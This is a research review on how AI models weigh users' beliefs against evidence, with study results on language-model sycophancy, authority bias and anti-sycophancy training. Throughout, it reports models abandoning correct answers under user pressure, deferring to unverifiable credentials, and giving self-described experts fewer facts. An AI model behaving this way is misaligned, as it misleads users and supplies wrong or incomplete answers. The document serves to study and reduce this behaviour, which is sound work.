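Suppose that, for the same 1,000 patients, a missed clot counts as a loss of 100 units and an unnecessary scan as a loss of 20. A scan is then worthwhile if the chance of a clot is above one in six. From the record alone, every patient has a 10% chance, so the best policy is to scan nobody. That misses 100 clots, an average loss of 10 units per patient. If the doctor's suspicion is also known, the best policy is to scan the 195 suspected patients. That results in 135 unnecessary scans and 40 missed clots, an average loss of 6.7 units per patient. The doctor's judgement is worth the difference, 3.3 units per patient.

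If an unnecessary scan counts as a loss of only 1 unit, the best policy is to scan everyone, because even patients whose doctors don't suspect a clot have a 5% chance of one. The doctor's suspicion then has no value for the decision, although it is as informative as before. An AI should still change its estimate after hearing from the doctor, but it should give the same advice.

Two sources can also be more useful together than separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, each source is useless alone but valuable to someone who already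 has the other.

In practice, researchers estimate these values by training one predictor with the human's decisions and one without, then comparing the choices each would lead to on new cases. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use this comparison in *Explanations are a Means to an End* to check for private information. If adding human decisions to the AI's features raises the best achievable payoff, the people knew something the features did not contain. Guo and colleagues warn that with complex data such as images, a flexible predictor can memorise the cases, which makes the features look perfectly informative and the human decisions look redundant.

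Guo and colleagues applied their measure to chest X-rays. They used blood test results as the truth so that they would not judge radiologists by other radiologists' opinions. Radiologists' written reports added information to each of the five AI models tested, and each model added information to the reports.

They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's help. Two of the six facts about each house carried meaningless labels, so people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, and another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers made the two about equally accurate, but by their measure, the six-fact AI could add more than twice as much to people's own guesses. People got little of this extra benefit: the six-fact AI's advice reduced their average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with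 6.0 for the four-fact AI's. When the display highlighted the facts that people had been missing, the reductions were 6.9 points with the six-fact AI and 5.3 with the other.

Even more information was lost when people tried to detect faked videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

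### Treating shared evidence as independent

A second opinion may rest on the same evidence as the first. People who overlook this, an error economists call correlation neglect, count the same evidence twice. In the rare-disease example, suppose the doctor and the AI both raised flags because of the same laboratory result. The second flag then adds no information, and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. Someone who treats the two flags as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

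Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake does more harm than the second opinion does good. For squared error and similar measures, they show that

actual benefit of the AI = value of the AI's information given the person's − cost of misusing it

Their model treats each party's opinion as the average of a number of equally good clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Suppose that a person has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which the person has too, so λ is 0.8. Suppose also that the person's ten clues together are as informative as what was known beforehand. On a scale where prior knowledge alone gives a mean squared error of 1, the results are:

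| Who estimates | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.500 |
| The person, making ideal use of the AI's opinion | 0.493 |
| The person, treating the AI's opinion as independent | 0.528 |

The AI has one new clue to offer, yet hearing from it makes the person worse. In this model, someone who neglects correlation always benefits from the AI if less than half of its clues are shared. If more than half are shared, the AI helps only when

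τ_AI > (τ_prior + τ_person) × (2λ − 1)

where τ is precision, or one divided by the error variance of each source. In the example, the AI would need a precision above 1.2 and has only 0.5.

This arithmetic applies whichever party is the human. Suppose an AI has the ten clues and a user's opinion rests on five, four of which the AI already has. If the AI treats the opinion as independent, its error rises from 0.500 to 0.528. If it ignores the user, its error is only 0.007 higher than if it had weighted the opinion correctly. A user's belief can therefore contain information the AI lacks and still make the answer worse if the AI gives it too much weight.

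The model is theoretical, and real evidence rarely comes in equal, countable clues, but the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made the same mistake. The model can also help predict when a measured overlap will go out of date. If an AI improves by extracting more from the same kinds of data, the share of its clues that people already have should stay roughly constant. If it gains access to new kinds of data, such as nurses' notes, the overlap can change and someone has to measure it again.

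### What the tests require

All of these methods require data on what happened in each case, whatever the expert decided. Often nobody has that data. When a bail judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

The methods also assume that the judgement does not affect the outcome. On a hospital ward, acting on a clinician's worry can prevent the event it predicts or help cause it. Researchers can avoid this by collecting predictions that nobody acts on, but clinicians who think a patient is in danger will rarely stay silent.

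A negative result may mean that there were too few cases. With 100 matched pairs of bleeding patients instead of 1,000, only six pairs could change the error. Five of the six favoured the doctors, which gives a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A positive result shows only that some of the judgements add information, and those could all come from a few perceptive doctors.

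A single conversation doesn't provide enough information to test whether the user's judgement adds any. Someone who types "I suspect a lung clot" into a chatbot provides one judgement, usually with no outcome to check it against and no matching case whose judgement could be swapped with it. Results from other people can suggest how informative such a suspicion tends to be, but only if those people could observe their patients about as well as the user can, and the AI they were tested against had data similar to the chatbot's.

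## How much weight do language models give to what users believe?

Language models often change their answers when a user states a belief. The older explanation is that training teaches them to please people. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same message, ask which they prefer, and reward the model for replies like the preferred ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 such choices using 23 features of the replies, such as how truthful or assertive they were. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies.

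Later evidence weakens this explanation without refuting it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection of human choices, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, people favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in one collection and the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points in another. So human ratings reward misplaced agreement in some settings and slightly punish it in others. Even ratings that reward agreement only when the user is right could teach a model to agree more generally.

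### The same wrong answer from different sources

If models defer mainly to please the user, a claim from anyone else should have much less effect. Shapira and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of the wrong option that another model picked as most plausible. Only the source of the claim varied. In some prompts the user wrote "I believe the answer is" followed by the option. In others the user attributed the answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In the rest, the model called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer.

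The models followed wrong answers from every kind of source. They followed the user more often than the friend, but followed credible sources far more often than either. A tendency to please the user doesn't explain why a textbook influenced them more than the user did.

The models give slightly more weight to the user's view than to the friend's, and this difference is harder to interpret. It could reflect a remaining tendency to seek the user's approval. It could also be a reasonable response to evidence, since the model gets the friend's view secondhand from a user who hasn't endorsed it.

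Shapira and colleagues also gave an unnamed source a track record, telling the model that it was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed it more often as the percentage rose, which is the right direction. Bayes' rule also indicates how much more each record should count. Suppose a question has ten options, and the source is right with probability p and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. When the source names an option, the likelihood ratio for that option against any other one is

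p ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ 9) = 9p ÷ (1 − p)

| Stated accuracy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 81 |

Even the source that is usually wrong deserves some weight, because random guessing among ten options would be right only 10% of the time. But real mistakes cluster on tempting options, and the experimenters deliberately picked a tempting one, so the appropriate ratios are probably lower than these. The experiment also counted changed answers rather than changes in confidence, so it shows that the models respond to a source's stated track record, but not whether they respond by the right amount.

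The lookup tool had one of the strongest effects, but most models moved nearly as much when a user merely reported that the tool had returned the same answer. They should have moved less, because a user may have misread the result or made it up.

In another test, the user and an outside source, such as a professor, each backed a different wrong option in the same prompt. The researchers repeated each prompt with the two options swapped, so that neither side had the more tempting option overall. When the models abandoned their correct answer, they chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

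### When the user cannot see the answer

A model could still endorse a user's answer that it judges to be wrong, to please the user. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models who would see their answers. In one condition, the user would see the model's answer and could reply. In the other, only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness.

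The user's false belief moved answers toward the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions. This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether approval affected the score. They also added a side task. In one version, a choice called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way, so the better choice depended on the audience. In other versions, SAFE always earned more, which would expose a model that chose RELAY whenever the user would receive the response. The checks indicated that the models understood who the audience was and could act on it.

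This is evidence against approval-seeking as the whole explanation, because a model that agreed only to please the user should have gone back to the correct answer when the user couldn't see its response.

The result does not show where the behaviour came from. Training on human ratings could have created a tendency to agree that persists whether or not anyone is watching. The test may also have been too mild to provoke much flattery, because the instructions said that approval did not affect the score, even when the user was watching, and the model answered with a single letter, which left little room for tact.

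Personal details also seem to make models more likely to agree with a user, even when those details are not evidence that the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages that invited misplaced agreement, sometimes with a profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised the rate, even when the details were about a different person, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

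### Certain and uncertain models

How far a claim should move an answer also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measure this with a method called MUSE. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, with some randomness in how it picks its words. They then calculate the entropy of its answers, a measure of how spread out they are:

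H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of repeats in which the model chose option a. The entropy is 0 bits if the model gives the same answer every time, 1 bit if it divides its answers equally between two options, and 2 bits if it divides them equally among four.

The model then chooses from four options, one of which is correct. Next, the researchers offer it a fifth option, which is always wrong, and ask it to decide between that option and its first choice. The table shows how often models switched, first on questions where they gave the same answer every time and then on questions where their answers varied.

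| Questions | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.4 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 7.0% → 77.2% | 5.5% → 21.9% | 10.1% → 37.6% |
| Business | 10.0% → 53.6% | 13.9% → 29.9% | 16.2% → 29.9% |
| Medical diagnosis | 24.9% → 48.2% | 16.6% → 18.1% | 29.0% → 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.3% → 54.5% | 9.8% → 16.3% | 24.5% → 35.1% |

The models generally switched more often when they were uncertain, as expected from Bayes' rule, because a weak prior takes less evidence to overturn. The effect varied widely. GPT-5.4's switching hardly changed on diagnosis questions, and Olmo 3.1 switched slightly less often on business questions when uncertain. The most striking figure, Llama's 77.2%, comes from few cases. Llama's overall switching rate in economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was uncertain about only around 4% of the questions, or roughly 35.

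Guo and colleagues call a model's change of answer "pure sycophancy" if it had previously given the same answer every time, and they attribute the change to training that rewards agreement. The experiment does not show enough to justify that label.

A model can give the same answer 100 times and still be wrong, because it may have learned a false fact. Reconsidering may therefore be sensible when someone suggests an alternative, even if the alternative is also wrong. The researchers counted every switch, whether or not the first answer was correct.

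Identical answers also don't prove that the model is completely certain. A model that gives a different answer 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving the same answer in all 100 tries. With the 50 tries used for GPT-5.4, a model that gives a different answer 6% of the time has about the same chance.

The main experiment also contained no user belief for the model to flatter. The prompt said "Consider this alternative option" and asked the model to re-evaluate the question. Some models may have treated the request itself as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A model's confidence in its first answer might also have come from comparing only the original four options, without the fifth. To show that training on human ratings caused the switches, the researchers would need to compare each model with a version from before that training, which they leave to future work.

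MUSE is still useful because it shows that we can't tell from a single switching rate why a model resists users. The rate can be low because the model weighs users' claims well, or because the test questions were easy for it.

In the first of two follow-up experiments, models switched more when the suggested option was the wrong answer they had favored most beforehand. In the second, the researchers replaced the suggestion's neutral wording with "I believe the correct answer is" or with the view of an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more as the stated authority rose. More authoritative wording affected GPT-5.4's answers to the economics questions mainly when the model was uncertain. It made Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 switch more often even when they were certain.

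### Credentials without information

Several experiments in 2026 tested the effect of credentials alone. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. In each prompt, they told the model that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. They decided at random whether that answer was right, so it was no evidence of the correct answer, whatever the group was called.

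The label made a large difference. When nine experts backed the wrong answer, the models gave that answer 36.5% of the time on reading questions, compared with 16.0% when nine language models backed it. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on reasoning questions, and 63.9% and 38.7% on ethics questions. Friends had about the same influence as other language models. The models would have given some of these wrong answers without any suggestion, particularly on ethics questions, but that doesn't explain the gap between the labels.

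Bajaj and Tiganj's second experiment set one person against one language model. The models seldom changed their original answer. When they did, they moved to an expert's side in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question, but to a friend's side in only 28% to 40%.

These results don't show that the models gave experts too much weight. The models had no information that the experts' answers were random, and real experts are usually right more often than friends. If each expert is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, nine who agree provide a likelihood ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁹, or about 2,050. Even a model that assigned 99% probability to the opposite answer should then assign about 95% to the experts' answer. By that standard, the models gave nine experts too little weight. But real experts share training and textbooks, so they often make the same mistakes, and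 a user's claim that nine experts agree may be false, so the appropriate weight is much harder to determine than the experiment's random answers suggest.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied expertise in smaller steps. They tested 11 models that anyone can download on questions in algebra, law and medicine, adding a single line such as "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". The clearest case was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly without an endorsement. The table shows how its accuracy changed when one was added.

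| Who endorses the answer | Correct answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's endorsement had a large effect in both directions, and it also made the model more confident when the endorsed answer was wrong. The student results are odder, because the model did worse after a first-year student endorsed the correct answer than after the student endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's opinion is weak evidence for an answer, but it is rarely evidence against it.

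The pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen 2.5, for instance, did better on algebra after wrong endorsements than with no endorsement at all. Trust in authority does not easily explain this, which suggests that some of the changes came from the test method. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each answer letter without letting it write out its reasoning, and several models had very low accuracy to begin with. The results may therefore not apply to a model that works through the problem before answering.

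Models seem to give less weight to users' claims about their own expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in which such claims changed the rate of sycophancy by no more than 4.4%. The paper suggests that models may discount a sentence like "I am a professor" because any user can write it. That would be sensible, but a user can just as easily write that a board-certified physician agrees, and models seem to discount that claim less.

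Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the effects of citing a verified source and claiming expertise, using the same wrong answers to trivia questions. One prompt said "According to the verified source, the answer is", with no evidence that anyone had verified it. The other said "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". In seven of eight models, the verified-source prompt overturned between 45% and 88% of answers that had been correct, and in most of them it had more effect than the expert prompt. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not become more likely to give the wrong answer after either. In the five models where the researchers varied the wording further, hedged suggestions had the least influence and those described as verified had the most.

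Kumar and Chopra also studied the models whose internal activity they could access. They recorded how that activity changed when a source endorsed a wrong answer and when a user did, then removed each pattern in turn.

| Model | Pattern removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
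| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |

Removing either pattern mainly affected agreement with the matching speaker. The effects were less distinct in a third model, OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. The two patterns were also very similar. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each pattern encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small remainder encodes who.

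This qualifies Shapira and colleagues' view that sycophancy is part of a general process of updating. They also support that view by showing that sycophancy and updating share some of a model's internal weights. Deference to users and deference to sources appear to overlap only partly, so a developer who reduces one should measure whether the other has fallen too.

### Experts who receive fewer facts

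A claim of expertise can also change what a model tells the user. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented users, including a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background and a 40-year-old lung specialist who smoked in secret. They checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, prescription medicines and withdrawal symptoms.

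In five of the six models, the self-described experts received fewer of these facts than the novices.

| Model | Facts for novices (out of 7) | Facts for experts (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.17 | 2.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.42 | 3.44 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.72 | 4.92 |

The two Gemini models gave experts 0.53 and 0.34 fewer facts, possibly because they assumed the experts already knew the basics. This assumption is often fair, and a lung specialist may find a list of nicotine products tiresome. But it can lead a model to leave out what the person needs. Yousefi and colleagues point out that a specialist may know that a medicine exists without ever having considered taking it. In one answer, Claude Sonnet gave the lung specialist only two of the seven kinds of fact and devoted much of the reply to the shame that doctors who smoke may feel.

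The experts also had an advantage, because all six models were less likely to refer them to a doctor or another authority. Claude Haiku did so in 9% of its answers to experts and 61% of its answers to novices.

The audit can't show that expertise alone caused these differences, because the invented users also differed in occupation and smoking history. The researchers counted facts by matching words, so they could have missed facts that a model stated in more technical language. The answers date from April and May 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

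Adding an instruction to give every user the same core facts narrowed the gap between novices and experts in three of the five models. So at least part of the gap came from how the models selected what to include, and a developer can change that.

In the exam experiments, credentials made a model more likely to adopt an answer, while in this audit they seem to have made it less thorough. In both cases, the model treated a credential it could not check as evidence of what someone knows.

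### Reliability and its outward signs

Language models give more weight to claims that appear reliable. They generally favor sources with better stated track records, experts over friends, and textbooks over unsupported opinions. This is reasonable because these signs often accompany correct answers in ordinary life. But experimenters can still sway the models by attaching the same signs to random or false answers.

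A better test would compare signs of expertise with a track record the model can observe. For example, researchers could show a model a self-described expert getting 15 of 20 answers wrong and a friend getting 15 right, then have the two disagree about a new question. If the model sided with the friend, it would be relying on past accuracy rather than the label. None of these experiments does this. Even the track records were only stated in the prompt, with no past answers for the model to check.

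Following signs also favours users who know which words to use. A doctor who has examined a patient and writes "I suspect a lung clot" offers an unsupported first-person opinion, the form that had relatively little influence in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has never seen the patient but writes that a specialist has confirmed the clot will probably have more influence.

The doctor's opinion matters because it draws on private information about the case. Users in most of these experiments also have no such information, because an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it. The experiments can show that a model gives too much weight to a claim that adds no information, but not whether it would give enough weight to a belief based on something only the user has seen.

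## What is lost when a model is trained to resist the user's beliefs?

Developers can reduce factual sycophancy by training a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees. The model may learn this by getting better at recognising claims that deserve little weight, or by becoming less likely to change its answer whatever the user says. Either change improves its score on a test in which the user is always wrong. To tell them apart, researchers have to add cases in which the model should change its answer.

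### Training only to resist

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran an early test of this kind. They had two small language models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn to compare where each one led. They trained one version of each tested model only on examples of resisting a wrong claim, another only on examples of accepting a right one, and a third on a balanced mix. In the final test, half of the dialogues pushed the model from a correct answer toward a wrong one, and half did the opposite. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

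| Training | 8B keeps a correct answer | 8B accepts a correction | 70B keeps a correct answer | 70B accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training made the smaller model twice as likely to keep a correct answer but only a third as likely to accept one from the user. The larger model lost most of its openness to correct answers from the user and got no better at keeping its own. In some training runs it learned to refuse to answer questions at all, so its 13.7% score probably reflects those refusals as well as resistance to the user's beliefs.

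These models are old now, but how the balanced version decided whether to change its answer still matters. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the smaller model's decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. It switched when it gave the proposed answer the higher probability. That suits trivia, because a model that can't recall a name may still recognise it. It doesn't help with a fact the model never had, such as how a patient's face has changed.

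*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) also found that models trained to resist users often reject correct answers from them. A simulated user offered the right answer to 1,000 questions that the models had got wrong, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models whose training also shaped how they reasoned accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

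### Two rates instead of one

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of change separately. A model first answers a question on its own. If it is right, a simulated user applies pressure by writing "I think the answer is", a wrong answer, and "Are you sure?" If it is wrong, the model receives a note that supports the correct answer. The note appears either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, with "I think" in front of the same text. This gives two rates:

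unsupported yielding = correct answers abandoned after pressure ÷ all answers correct at first

warranted updating = wrong answers corrected after the note ÷ all answers wrong at first

The questions came from four datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA covers obscure people and places, EX-FEVER has true-or-false claims that take several facts to check, and AQuA has algebra problems. The notes were Wikipedia passages or explanations written by people, including worked solutions for the algebra. Before any training, the four open models had these average rates:

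| Model | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a reference note | Updating on the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

In every model, the same note corrected fewer answers when it was presented as the user's own claim. Giving a user's claim somewhat less weight is reasonable for facts, because the user may misremember what a reference work contains. It is harder to defend for algebra, where the model can check each step regardless of who wrote it. Yet Gemma's rate of updating on the algebra questions fell from 75.9% to 51.9% when the note was presented as the user's claim.

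Ma and colleagues then trained each model in three ways: to resist pressure, to update, and to do both (joint training). They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more likely. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama-3.1-8B's rates on new questions.

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating (reference note) | Updating (user's claim) |
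|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Against pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The EX-FEVER result is the worst. Before training, on a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the model yielded to pressure 91% of the time and corrected 80% of its errors after reading the reference note. If it started from similar rates on the new questions, training reduced them to about 58% and 26%, respectively. The model changed its answers less often, but it still yielded to insistence without evidence more often than it corrected its errors when given evidence.

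On PopQA, the same training improved every measure. This may be because a PopQA note often states the answer outright, so even a model that resists changing its answer can copy it, while an EX-FEVER note requires the model to combine several facts and reverse its verdict.

Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 at least one measure of updating got worse. The other four all involved Qwen3, which seldom yielded before training and yielded more afterward. Training only for updating could increase yielding. On the algebra questions, it raised the share of errors that Llama-3.1 corrected by 15.0 percentage points, but also raised its rate of yielding by 11.7 points.

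Joint training improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations and made at least one worse in the other 7. A loss of any size counts as worse. Gemma on EX-FEVER, for example, counts as a trade-off because its updating on reference notes fell by 0.5 points, although its yielding fell by 15.4. The trade-off is common, but teaching both behaviours together often removes it.

Ma and colleagues also identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on TruthfulQA, and 32 to 45 of the 50 were the same for both. Two random sets would share almost none. A pressure message and a supporting note changed the models' internal activity in similar directions. But the researchers measured each change against a baseline with no second message. Any follow-up would change the activity somewhat, so part of the similarity may have nothing to do with weighing claims.

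### Resisting users and resisting textbooks

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern among already released models. Besides their source and audience experiments, they compared how often a model adopted an answer backed by the user with how often it adopted one backed by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

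Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it would look far better on an ordinary sycophancy test. But Opus 5 also followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. It distinguished less between credible sources and the user. Its odds of following a credible source were about 1.4 times its odds of following the user, compared with about 14 times for Sonnet 5.

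Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, which would weaken the effect of any contradiction. To rule this out, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself. They gave it standing instructions not to agree too readily with the user, and in two small open models they also altered the internal activity directly. Although the instructions mentioned no other source, the models followed experts and textbooks less, as well as the user, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

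### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

To find out whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, Shapira and colleagues removed weights from the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and each of these models has billions of them. The method has four steps:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt.
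2. Estimate how much less likely those replies would become if each weight were zero.
3. Estimate how much the same change would disturb the model's replies to neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and protect the weights that matter most for these.
4. Among the remaining weights, set the 1,000 with the highest scores from step 2 to zero.

Testing billions of weights one by one would take too long, so step 2 uses a shortcut from calculus. Let ℓ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sycophantic reply. Removing a weight w should raise ℓ by about

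−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

where ∂ℓ/∂w is how fast ℓ rises as w increases. If w is 0.02 and the rate is −5, removing the weight should raise ℓ by 0.1, which makes the reply about 10% less likely. The estimate ignores how weights interact, so the real evidence comes from how the model behaves after the removal.

Pruning lowered Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same kinds of user message. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left the rate at 57.4%. Scores on general tests stayed close to the original. But the pruned models also responded less to reliable sources, which had played no part in choosing which weights to remove. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log odds toward the answer it supported.

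| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a reliable correction by 53% and the effect of a user's false claim by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%, respectively.

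However, some of the updating that pruning removed was probably excessive. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly has a likelihood ratio of 27. Llama's original shift of 6.14 multiplies the odds by about 460, while the pruned model's shift of 2.86 multiplies them by about 17, which is closer to 27. This comparison is rough because small models tend to give extreme probabilities.

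Shapira and colleagues then repeated the four steps with examples in which reliable sources, rather than a user, had changed the model's answer. Of the 1,000 weights this selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples reproduced only 85% of the original weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen, so those are the highest overlaps one could expect. A selection based on plain factual recall overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about 1%.

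The two behaviours therefore share many important weights, though most of the weights selected for one were not selected for the other. Some of the shared weights may just process sentences expressing support for or doubt about an answer, since the examples for both behaviours contained such sentences and the factual-recall examples did not.

### Attempts to separate the two

Ma and colleagues tried to pull the behaviours apart by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it answers. They computed a pattern y for yielding and a pattern u for updating, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. For y, this gives

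y − ((y·u) ÷ (u·u)) × u

Orthogonalising a vector to u leaves it at right angles to u. A setting counted as selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36.

That is weak evidence, because the test had only 120 questions. In the best setting for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points and updating rose by 4.5 and 1.5 points, or about five, three and one questions. Among 36 settings, a few would probably pass by chance.

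Steering without such a correction can do harm even when a model is rarely sycophantic. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a pattern meant to capture sycophancy actually captured agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time, but steering still reduced its agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30%.

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt includes a sentence such as "I believe the answer is B." In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat such sentences as irrelevant cues. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of the method and tested them with both correct and wrong cues. Training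 reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, even on the same questions.

This happens because a model can meet the training goal perfectly by ignoring the cue. The training data also encouraged ignoring it, since the cue was right on only 239 of 1,213 questions, or about 20%, which is no better than choosing one of four options at random. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted the target answers to reflect whether the cue was right, the training mostly became less effective against wrong cues without becoming selective.

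*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) deliberately teaches a model that cues don't predict its reward, using training data in which cues support right and wrong answers equally often. The trained model still did well when the cue was right. That may only mean it could find the answer by itself, which doesn't help when the user has the only relevant fact.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, came closest to cleanly separating social pressure from evidence. On artificial questions with known probabilities, they ran a model once on the full prompt and once on a copy with the pressure removed and the evidence kept. They then copied part of the model's internal state from the second run into the first. The model resisted all of the pressure and accepted all of the evidence in 300 test cases. A version that needed only one run scored 73% on resisting and 97% on updating, while ordinary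 training to resist cut updating to 1%. But the two-run method works only if someone can delete the pressure and leave the evidence, which isn't possible when the same words carry both, as in "I suspect a lung clot."

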